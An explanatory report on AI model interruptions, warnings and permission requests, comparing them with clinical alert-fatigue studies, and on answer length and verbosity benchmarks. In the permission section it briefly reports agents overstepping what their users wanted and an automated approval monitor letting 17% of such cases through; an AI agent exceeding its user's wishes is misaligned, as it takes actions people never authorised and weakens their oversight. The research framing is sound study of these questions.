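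*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body so often reacts to dangers that aren't there. If running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 out of 100 escapes are false alarms, but the animal is still right to run each time. Likewise, an assistant's warnings can have low precision and still be worth sending if the rare true case would be bad enough.

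Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of fraud from a 1 in 100,000 chance, so with a threshold this low, almost any payment to a new account could trigger a warning. Nesse's calculation also assumes that the response gives complete protection, but a warning protects only a user who heeds it. People respond less as false alarms pile up, so each needless warning raises the probability of fraud needed to justify the next one. If the user would act on only one true warning in ten, the expected benefit falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,500.

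Better information helps more than a better threshold. An assistant can check whether the account name matches the invoice before interrupting the user, which takes computing time but none of the user's attention. It can also make the warning less demanding, for example by putting one line on the payment screen, where the user is already looking. Fu and colleagues also want hard safety constraints, so that a cost-benefit test can't suppress a critical security warning. These constraints protect the user when the assistant has badly underestimated a danger, but only if few warnings are exempt from the test.

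### Ten apps with the same news

Horvitz's basic calculation treats each message separately and compares sending it now with not sending it, but the assistant can often send it later. Say there is a 50% chance that the traveller in the meeting doesn't know about the gate. Interrupting takes 10 minutes of the traveller's time and saves an expected 15, a net gain of 5, so under the basic rule the assistant sends the message. But if the meeting ends well before boarding, a message afterward takes 2 minutes and the net gain is 13. Tang and colleagues count this option of speaking later as part of the value of silence. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel had already weighed the harm of deferring an alert against the harm of interrupting.

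The rule can still waste time when several senders each apply it correctly. Suppose ten apps receive news of the gate change, including the airline's, the airport's and the traveller's calendar. Each estimates a 20% chance that the traveller doesn't know, which makes the expected saving 6 minutes for 2 minutes of reading, so each sends a message. The traveller then spends 20 minutes reading to save an expected 6, because only the first message can be news to them. Ten different messages can also be too many if they all arrive on an afternoon when the user has time for only three.

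Economists have studied this problem in junk mail and telemarketing. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models people who decide how much attention to give such messages based on their average benefit, so a sender who adds a poor message makes people less willing to look at the good ones. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) examines ways to shift screening from receivers to senders, who know what the messages contain, by making messages more expensive to send. The senders in these models pursue their own interests, but ten apps designed to help the user can do the same damage if none of them has access to what the others have sent.

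The rule still works if one assistant applies it to all the messages together. The assistant can drop the nine duplicates and account for the attention each remaining message takes from the others. Tang and colleagues do this by limiting the total burden of interruptions over time, which raises the benefit every message must provide. If the user has time for three messages and the fourth best would have gained them 5 minutes, a message is worth sending only if it gains them more than 5 minutes.

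Some early evidence suggests that this wider view helps with questions, too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested agents with an interruption budget, a fixed limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Under the same budget, agents that planned around the limit scored 4.5 points higher than agents that applied a value test to each question separately, though both groups asked roughly the same number of questions. Part of the gap may come from the value test itself, which measured how much a question would clarify the request, only a rough proxy for its benefit to the user.

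### Messages that protect someone else

The calculation so far includes only the user's own gains and losses. On that basis, an assistant would not warn a user who is about to email colleagues' salaries to the whole company if only the colleagues would be harmed. Most people would want the warning, and would be angry to learn that the assistant had noticed and kept quiet.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a phone app called GoodSAM interrupts volunteers entirely for the sake of strangers. When someone's heart stops, the app alerts volunteers nearby, within 500 metres in the city, so that they can start resuscitation before the ambulance comes. Delardes, Gregers and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,196 cases in *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests*. After adjustment for differences such as the patient's age, the odds of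 survival were 37% higher when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than when no volunteer came. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 2% to 85%, and other differences between the cases may explain part of it.

Volunteers arrived after the ambulance in 594 of the 1,158 cases they attended, and in those cases they made no measurable difference to survival. They had still interrupted what they were doing, and some may have seen something distressing. So the expected-value rule applies here too, where the benefit is the patient's life and the probability is the chance of arriving first.

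The simplest reply to the objection is to count other people's interests too, but with a limit. Without one, the assistant would be justified in sending charity appeals all day, since an appeal for a good charity takes ten seconds to read and might do a stranger more good than those ten seconds could do the user. GoodSAM avoids this problem because its volunteers have signed up and can decline any alert. The salary warning needs no such agreement because it concerns harm the user is about to cause. A charity appeal has neither justification, so the assistant should leave it out unless the user has asked for it.

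## What happens when most alerts are not worth reading

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after repeatedly seeing ones that rarely matter. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and continue. The software logs each choice, so researchers have had millions to study. An AI agent that asks permission before it acts gives its user a similar choice.

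### Why people ignore alerts

One possible reason is habituation. People respond less and less to something they see over and over. A habituated doctor hardly takes in an alert's content, and so may miss an important alert as easily as a trivial one.

An overloaded doctor would still pay attention to any single alert, but doesn't have time to work out which alerts matter because there are too many of them or the patient is too complicated.

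Or the doctor may have reasonably judged the alert irrelevant. If a patient has taken two drugs together for six years without trouble, the doctor learns nothing new from a warning about the combination and is right to dismiss it.

Doctors dismiss the alert with the same click in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A new colour or layout might help with habituation, and fewer alerts or simpler work might help with overload. If doctors are right to dismiss the alert, the hospital needs to fix the rule that triggers it, because making the alert more insistent would only take more of their time.

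The explanations also overlap. A doctor who has dismissed fifty irrelevant alerts has good reason to expect another, and may stop checking. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, note that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors respond less to other types, so a poor allergy rule could make them less likely to heed a good warning about drug interactions.

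### Rare dangers and false alarms

A system can catch nearly every danger and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 drug order in 100 is dangerous, and that the system catches 95% of the dangerous orders but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe orders. That makes 1,085 alerts, of which 95 are right, so the precision is about 9%. In general,

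precision = r·s / [r·s + (1 − r)·f]

where r is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders the system catches, and f is the share of safe orders it flags. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| | Alerts per 10,000 orders | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,085 | 9% |
| System catches every dangerous order | 1,090 | 9% |
| System flags 5% of safe orders | 590 | 16% |
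| System flags 1% of safe orders | 194 | 49% |
| Only 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous | 1,009 | 1% |

Better detection barely helps, because there are so few dangerous orders left to find. Flagging fewer safe orders helps a great deal.

In the original example, a doctor who overrides every alert unread is right 91% of the time but lets all 95 dangerous orders through. The alerts are still informative, because an order with an alert has a 9% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 1,800 for an order without one. Under the expected-value rule, a 9% chance of serious harm easily justifies a few seconds of reading, but it is hard to get someone to do that reading for the thousandth time.

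Real systems can come close to this figure. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven, or about 9%, justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant to the patient's situation or concerned problems that the doctor was already handling. Alerts about those problems can be medically correct and still waste the doctor's time.

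### How often doctors override drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, reviewers such as pharmacists and doctors typically compared patients' records with published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

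The ranges are wide partly because the alerts differ so much. Reviewers approved at least 63% of allergy alert overrides in every study that assessed them, but between 0% and 95% of drug interaction overrides. In one study of outpatient practices, doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts (77% versus 60%), but the interaction overrides were more worrying because reviewers approved only 12% of them, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

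Alerts labeled severe can also be mostly irrelevant. At the hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed some of these overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts, so correcting one rule might have removed many of them.

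Override rates for allergy alerts have risen over time. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) covers ten years of allergy alerts for opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals (342,338 alerts according to the abstract, 355,179 according to the results section). The override rate reached 89.7% in 2013. Earlier research at one of the hospitals had found a rate for all allergy alerts of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002.

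Doctors at these hospitals did respond to some differences between alerts. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 69.9% of alerts for the exact drug in the allergy record and 90% of alerts for related drugs. Many of the recorded allergies were probably side effects such as nausea, which gave doctors another reason to distrust the warnings.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, usually after someone had recorded the allergy.

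An override doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. For 60% of those overrides, the doctor gave the reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, the alert worked, though it is counted as a failure in the log. But a stated reason is weak evidence, since doctors at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default one.

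### Habit, overload or good judgement

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether overload or habituation, which they call desensitization, better explains alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

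Clinicians who saw more patients were not measurably less likely to accept reminders. But for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, acceptance fell by 30%, which would take a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders down to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

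If habituation were the main cause, clinicians would have accepted new reminders less often over time. Only one of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow showed this pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

These results favour overload over habituation, but they are also consistent with clinicians using reasonable judgement. A clinician who has considered a reminder and rejected it has good reason to reject it again next month. When clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. Six new reminders are also a small sample. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general long before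 the new ones arrived.

Results from other studies conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. In another, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

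In the Alabama data, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had a record of taking the drug and 98.8% when there was no record. If they were overriding alerts because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, the second rate should have been lower. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Most of the overrides may have been correct, but it is hard to believe that clinicians were judging each alert separately. Masud and colleagues suggest that much of the overriding may be automatic.

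Dismissing an alert can begin as good judgement and become a habit. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described reading an alert properly the first time, deciding it wasn't relevant, and later dismissing it without remembering which drugs it mentioned. Another compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some became careful again after making a mistake, then slipped back when nothing went wrong for a while.

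Not all the doctors minded alerts they could dismiss quickly, and several said they could recognise a familiar one at a glance without feeling tired of it. Alerts that took real effort to interpret wore some of them out. The doctors tended to dismiss alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. They also wanted some alerts they weren't getting, such as a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

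People who can't fix a bad alarm may eventually turn it off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals disabled or avoided the alarms, which removes the true warnings along with the false ones.

### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

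Alerts can still do good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Hospitals have therefore tried to make doctors notice the important alerts, with mixed results.

Ranking alerts by severity is one approach. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the hospital that did not.

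Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with the rankings and 34% at the other, but the first hospital used a hard stop for these, which blocks the order outright, so doctors had no choice. The moderately severe alerts give a fairer comparison, with rates of again 29% and 10%. Even so, the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about these results, attributes the higher rate partly to fewer interruptive alerts, so the ranking may have helped simply by reducing their number.

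Blocking an order can also block the right treatment. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of a "nearly hard stop" at two Philadelphia hospitals. The stop applied when doctors ordered both warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked, doctors could place the order only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed both drugs.

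The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual intervention by a pharmacist. Clinicians who got the new alert dropped the order 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the others. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so obviously better that a comparison would be unethical. The board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients had not promptly received a drug they needed.

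Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. But Strom told *The Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* Either way, some patients needed the drug combination that the alert blocked, even though it was one of the few that Strom considered clearly dangerous.

An alert may do harm even when doctors can dismiss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. For half of the patients, an alert with a list of tests to order appeared whenever a clinician opened the record. Clinicians who recorded that they agreed or disagreed with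 the diagnosis saw no further alert for that patient for 48 hours.

The alert had no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those receiving usual care. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group.

That difference is alarming, but it comes from only 765 patients, and Wilson and colleagues decided to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. They therefore treat it as a hypothesis. They checked whether extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, and found that none did. They had run the trial without patients' consent because they assumed that an alert carried minimal risk.

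Later evidence is a little more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. It found no reduction in deaths, but kidney injury was less likely to worsen in patients whose doctors received alerts.

A more specific alert may also do better than a general one. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested an alert for patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that doctors stopped these drugs more often and that one subgroup of patients did better. This alert gave doctors something definite to do, whereas the earlier one mainly announced a diagnosis.

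### When an agent asks for permission

An agent has good reason to ask for approval before an action that spends money, affects other people, is hard to undo or goes beyond what the user clearly wanted. The agent may have misunderstood the task, and the user will have to live with the result. Unlike a clarifying question, a request for approval comes when the agent already has a specific action in mind, so the user will usually say yes.

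Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission by default before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

An approval lets the agent's action go ahead, as an override does for a doctor's order, and a high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. If 93% of the actions were fine, users who read every request carefully would approve 93% of them. Users who always clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%, so at least some people are reading some requests. The rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. A refusal doesn't prove that an action was dangerous either, since the user may have wanted it done differently.

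Experienced users also rely less on step-by-step approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without asking about each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

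*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious websites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about problems with a site's security certificate, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People don't dismiss every security warning, and how often they do depends on the type of warning and the browser.

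Habituation still plays a part. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week and only partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. The decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing appearance.

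An assistant could vary the look of its approval requests in the same way, but this would only reduce habituation. If nine requests in ten are unnecessary, a new design makes the user look more closely at those nine too. It makes more sense to remove the unnecessary requests first and keep a distinctive design for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Fewer requests without losing the check

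The safest way for an assistant to ask for permission less often is to remove the danger that made asking necessary. It can do this by working in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer from which it can't reach other files or unapproved websites. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code.

Suppose an agent used to make 50 requests a day and now makes 8. A user who glanced at each of the 50 for two seconds spent 100 seconds a day on them. Spending 15 seconds on each of the 8 takes 120 seconds, so the user can check each request much more carefully in almost the same total time.

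Agents can get a similar benefit by making actions reversible. An agent that moves old photos to a recycling folder has less need to ask than one that deletes them for good, and one that saves an email as a draft needs no permission until it is ready to send it. A single request can also cover many similar actions, such as renaming 40 files, but it should point out any that differ from the rest, because a user who approves "40 file changes" may not notice that one of them replaces last year's accounts.

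Asking less often is risky unless the agent can tell which actions are likely to do harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them would do harm. If it asks about every action, a user facing 1,000 requests might catch only 2 of the harmful ones. If it asks about only the 100 that look riskiest, and those include 8 of the harmful ones, an attentive user might catch 6. Asking less often would then prevent more harm, even though 2 harmful actions go ahead unreviewed. But if the agent is bad at recognising risk and includes only 1 of the 10 harmful actions, the user can catch at most 1.

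The number of harmful actions stopped depends on how many the agent shows the user and what share of those the user notices. Sending fewer requests raises the share noticed, but it can also mean the user is shown fewer of the harmful actions. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, uses an AI model to judge actions that would otherwise go to the user. In Anthropic's test, the model let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. A user who approves everything by reflex may do worse than that, but one who reads each request would probably do better.

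A high approval rate is therefore not enough reason to stop asking for approval. A user may approve 199 bank transfers out of 200, and stopping the other one may be worth more than all the time they spent checking. For frequent, low-risk actions such as opening a file in the project folder, the same approval rate is a good reason to stop asking. Ancker and colleagues' results also suggest cutting repeated requests first. If the user has allowed an agent to read a calendar for a task, it shouldn't need to ask again ten minutes later unless it needs to change the calendar or use it for something else.

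A request for approval should also state what the agent is about to do. "Allow this action?" leaves the user to work that out, and many won't bother. "Pay £240 for two nights at the Harbour Hotel, non-refundable?" takes a few more seconds to read but gives them the facts they need to decide and to catch mistakes, such as a booking for two nights when they asked for three.

### How an assistant's user differs from a doctor

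A doctor who receives a drug alert has already thought about the prescription and has the training to judge it. An assistant's user may be seeing the agent's proposed action for the first time. Dismissing an alert can therefore be an informed judgement in a way that a quick approval can't, so the medical evidence probably makes quick approvals look safer than they are.

Users also vary much more than clinicians in what they know. Nurse practitioners in Ancker and colleagues' study were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology. The gap between a programmer and someone who has never typed a computer command is far wider. If an agent asks someone to approve a command they can't read, they can only trust the agent or refuse, so the request takes their attention without providing much of a check.

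A drug alert usually appears while the doctor is working on a patient's prescription, so the relevant facts are fresh in their mind. But an agent's request may reach a user in the middle of other work, perhaps an hour after they set the task, so they have to recall what they asked for before they can judge the request.

Hospitals often have someone else to catch a mistake, such as the pharmacists who reviewed overrides of severe interaction alerts, while a person using an assistant at home usually has nobody to check their approvals. But most of what an assistant does is less dangerous than a drug order, and much of it is easier to reverse. The medical studies are therefore a better guide to how people respond when most alerts are unnecessary than to how many requests an assistant should make.

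## How long an answer should be

Unlike most of the messages discussed so far, an answer is requested by the user, so the assistant usually only has to decide how much to include. The rule for messages also applies to sentences. A sentence belongs in the answer if it is likely to be worth the attention it takes to read.

### What counts as verbosity

Length is the number of words in an answer. Detail is the information those words carry, such as facts, reasons, steps and exceptions. Padding is words that help no reader, such as "Great question!" or a closing summary of a three-line reply. Verbosity includes all padding, plus any detail that the particular reader doesn't need for their purpose.

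An answer is verbose if it includes words the user doesn't need, whatever its length. Someone who asks when the pharmacy closes today doesn't need the rest of the week's opening hours, but someone planning a week of visits does. A two-thousand-word summary of a contract may contain nothing unnecessary, while half of a twelve-word reply may be unnecessary.

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people who talk to each other follow a few shared rules, which he called maxims. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. For example, someone mending a car who asks for four screws expects to get four, rather than two or six.

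Grice had doubts about the second half of the maxim, since too much information might only waste time. But he also saw that extra information can mislead, because listeners assume a speaker has some reason for adding it. A user who asks whether yogurt is safe a day after its date, and gets a paragraph on food poisoning, may throw away good yogurt.

In *Relevance* (1986), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that a remark is more relevant the more it improves what the listener knows, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. One of their examples is a dinner guest, allergic to chicken, who phones to ask what is on the menu. If the host answers "We are serving meat," she understands easily but doesn't learn whether she can eat it. If the host answers "We are serving chicken," she learns that she can't. She would learn exactly as much from "Either we are serving chicken or 7² −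 3 is not 46," but she would have to do a sum first.

The shortest answer isn't always the easiest to read. Twenty words full of abbreviations can take more effort than forty plain ones. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) offers some evidence from real conversations about finance. Among answers with long words and sentences, the predicted rate of misunderstanding fell as the answers got longer, perhaps because the extra words explained the difficult ones.

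### Measuring the excess

To measure verbosity, a tester needs to know how long the answer should have been. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, chose 304 prompts for which almost everyone would want a short reply. Their test, YapBench, has 60 unclear inputs such as "help" or "42", where the assistant should just ask what the user means. The other prompts are 126 simple factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code.

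For each prompt, the team wrote a baseline, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. A model's score on the prompt is the number of extra characters it writes:

score = max(0, length of reply − length of baseline)

For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is "0", which is one character. A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on pressure and impurities has 147 characters, so it scores 146. The team takes a model's median score in each of the three groups, and the average of those medians is its overall score. These are some of the results for the 76 models they tested:

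| Median extra characters | Unclear input | Simple facts | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

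The overall scores range from 4 to nearly 240 extra words, assuming about six characters a word. Reading 240 words takes about a minute. The least verbose model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was one of the oldest. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the trend was weak, and models of the same age differed greatly.

Models also differed in which prompts they answered verbosely. GPT-5 added almost nothing when giving simple facts but a lot when the input was unclear, while GPT-4o did most of its over-explaining around lines of code. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the user wanted.

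YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, because nearly any model can answer its questions. A reply shorter than the baseline scores zero, the best possible score, even if it is useless. The test also has no prompts that call for a long answer, so a model that replied to everything in three words would come first. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps. Until then, a low score shows only that a model can keep its replies short when a short answer is enough.

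### Wordy when unsure

A model may also use more words because it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, called this "verbosity compensation" and compared it to people's hesitation when they are uncertain. They call a reply verbose if fewer words could carry the same meaning. This definition is narrower than the one above because it doesn't cover content the reader didn't need.

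One study gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and told the models to be as concise as possible. It counted replies of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o went over the limit on 29% of questions on average, and on 50% of those about books and films. The most concise model, Llama 3 70B, went over on 14%.

The verbose replies were usually worse. On questions about research papers, GPT-4o's concise replies contained on average 70% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 44% for its verbose replies, even though longer replies are more likely to include the right words by chance. Across all the models and question sets, the average gap was 12 percentage points, though verbose replies did better in a few cases.

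Zhang and colleagues then read verbose replies that weren't fully correct. Some repeated the question, and others added needless detail or formatting. One model's answer to a question about the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries was "It is very large". Another's answer to a question about what costumes some teenagers had to wear was "Pig, donkey, rabbit". A list like that includes something close to the right answer, but the reader has to guess which item it is.

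The likely explanation is how a language model picks each token from a range of possibilities. When it is confident, the answer itself is by far the most probable. When it is unsure, no single answer is that probable, so a safe opening, such as a restatement of the question, may be more probable than any of them. The model then has to finish the sentence it has begun. In the four models that Zhang and colleagues checked, longer replies were associated with greater uncertainty. Those models are more than two years old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones.

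*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often identified them as well as much more sophisticated methods did. But a long answer can be less reliable just because it makes more claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from supplied documents. Detailed answers scored 0.64 for faithfulness to the documents, compared with 0.82 for answers of one short sentence. After an adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored highest, so each claim in them was no less reliable, though the reader had more claims to check.

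If an assistant doesn't know, it should tell the user. "Probably 2019, but I'm not certain" gives the user a best guess and the doubt about it in six words, while three paragraphs of background would hide both.

### What length does to readers

Readers tend to take length as a sign that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that an AI model's answers were correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and some with a short one of 24 to 34 words. Others had only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

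People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

A few words about the model's confidence were more useful than a hundred words of explanation when the stated confidence matched the model's internal estimate. Steyvers and colleagues selected these cases and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

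*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, the length of an assistant's answers did not predict how persuasive they were. The versions of the assistant in that study differed by only about 21 words per answer, which may be too little to matter.

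Long answers can also hide what the user needs to see. In a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people more often skimmed long answers for the relevant parts and read shorter ones in full. When one assistant put questions to the user inside or at the end of long answers, only 1 person in 10 answered them directly, though nearly everyone had answered an earlier version's questions. Yet people said they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. A company that relied on what users say they like would probably make its assistant's answers longer.

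The best evidence about time spent comes from hospitals where AI drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit and send. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, analysed 10,679 replies by 122 doctors, 52 of whom received drafts. With the drafts, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. They saved no significant time on the reply itself, and their replies were 17.9% longer, so patients also had more to read.

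Other hospitals have had similar results. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians wrote faster when they used a draft, but they took longer to start writing, which cancelled the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. That relief may be valuable even without a time saving, since editing a draft can be less tiring than starting from nothing.

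Tai-Seale and colleagues print one 103-word draft beside the 59-word reply that the physician sent. The draft suggested an X-ray or physical therapy for a sore elbow and explained where to find test results that didn't exist yet. The physician replaced this with advice that an X-ray probably wouldn't show much and that an examination should come first. The physician kept only one sentence from the draft, "I'm glad to hear that your knee pain has improved on its own." It contains no medical information, but it shows the patient that someone has read their message, so a good editor applying the definition above would keep it too.

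### What short answers leave out

Cutting words can also make answers worse. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions, some of them based on satire and false reports. They gave the models either a neutral instruction or one to be brief, such as "Answer the question briefly". The instruction to be brief made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. A model needs a sentence or two to correct a false assumption in a question, and an answer of a few words may only have room to accept it.

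A short answer can also be true and still leave out what matters most. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday decisions. In one, the user has an attached garage and asks where to put a generator out of the rain. The danger is carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas in the exhaust that can drift indoors. Cahyono compared answers with and without a note in the assistant's memory that the user "prefers short, simple answers":

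| Answers missing a critical point | No stored preference | Prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the preference stored, 78% to 96% of the answers that left out a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. This is worse than padding, which a user can skim, because the user has no way to notice the missing warning. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, because every question in the test involved something important that the user hadn't asked about. Another limitation is that AI judges graded the answers, though Cahyono counted a point as missing only if two of them agreed.

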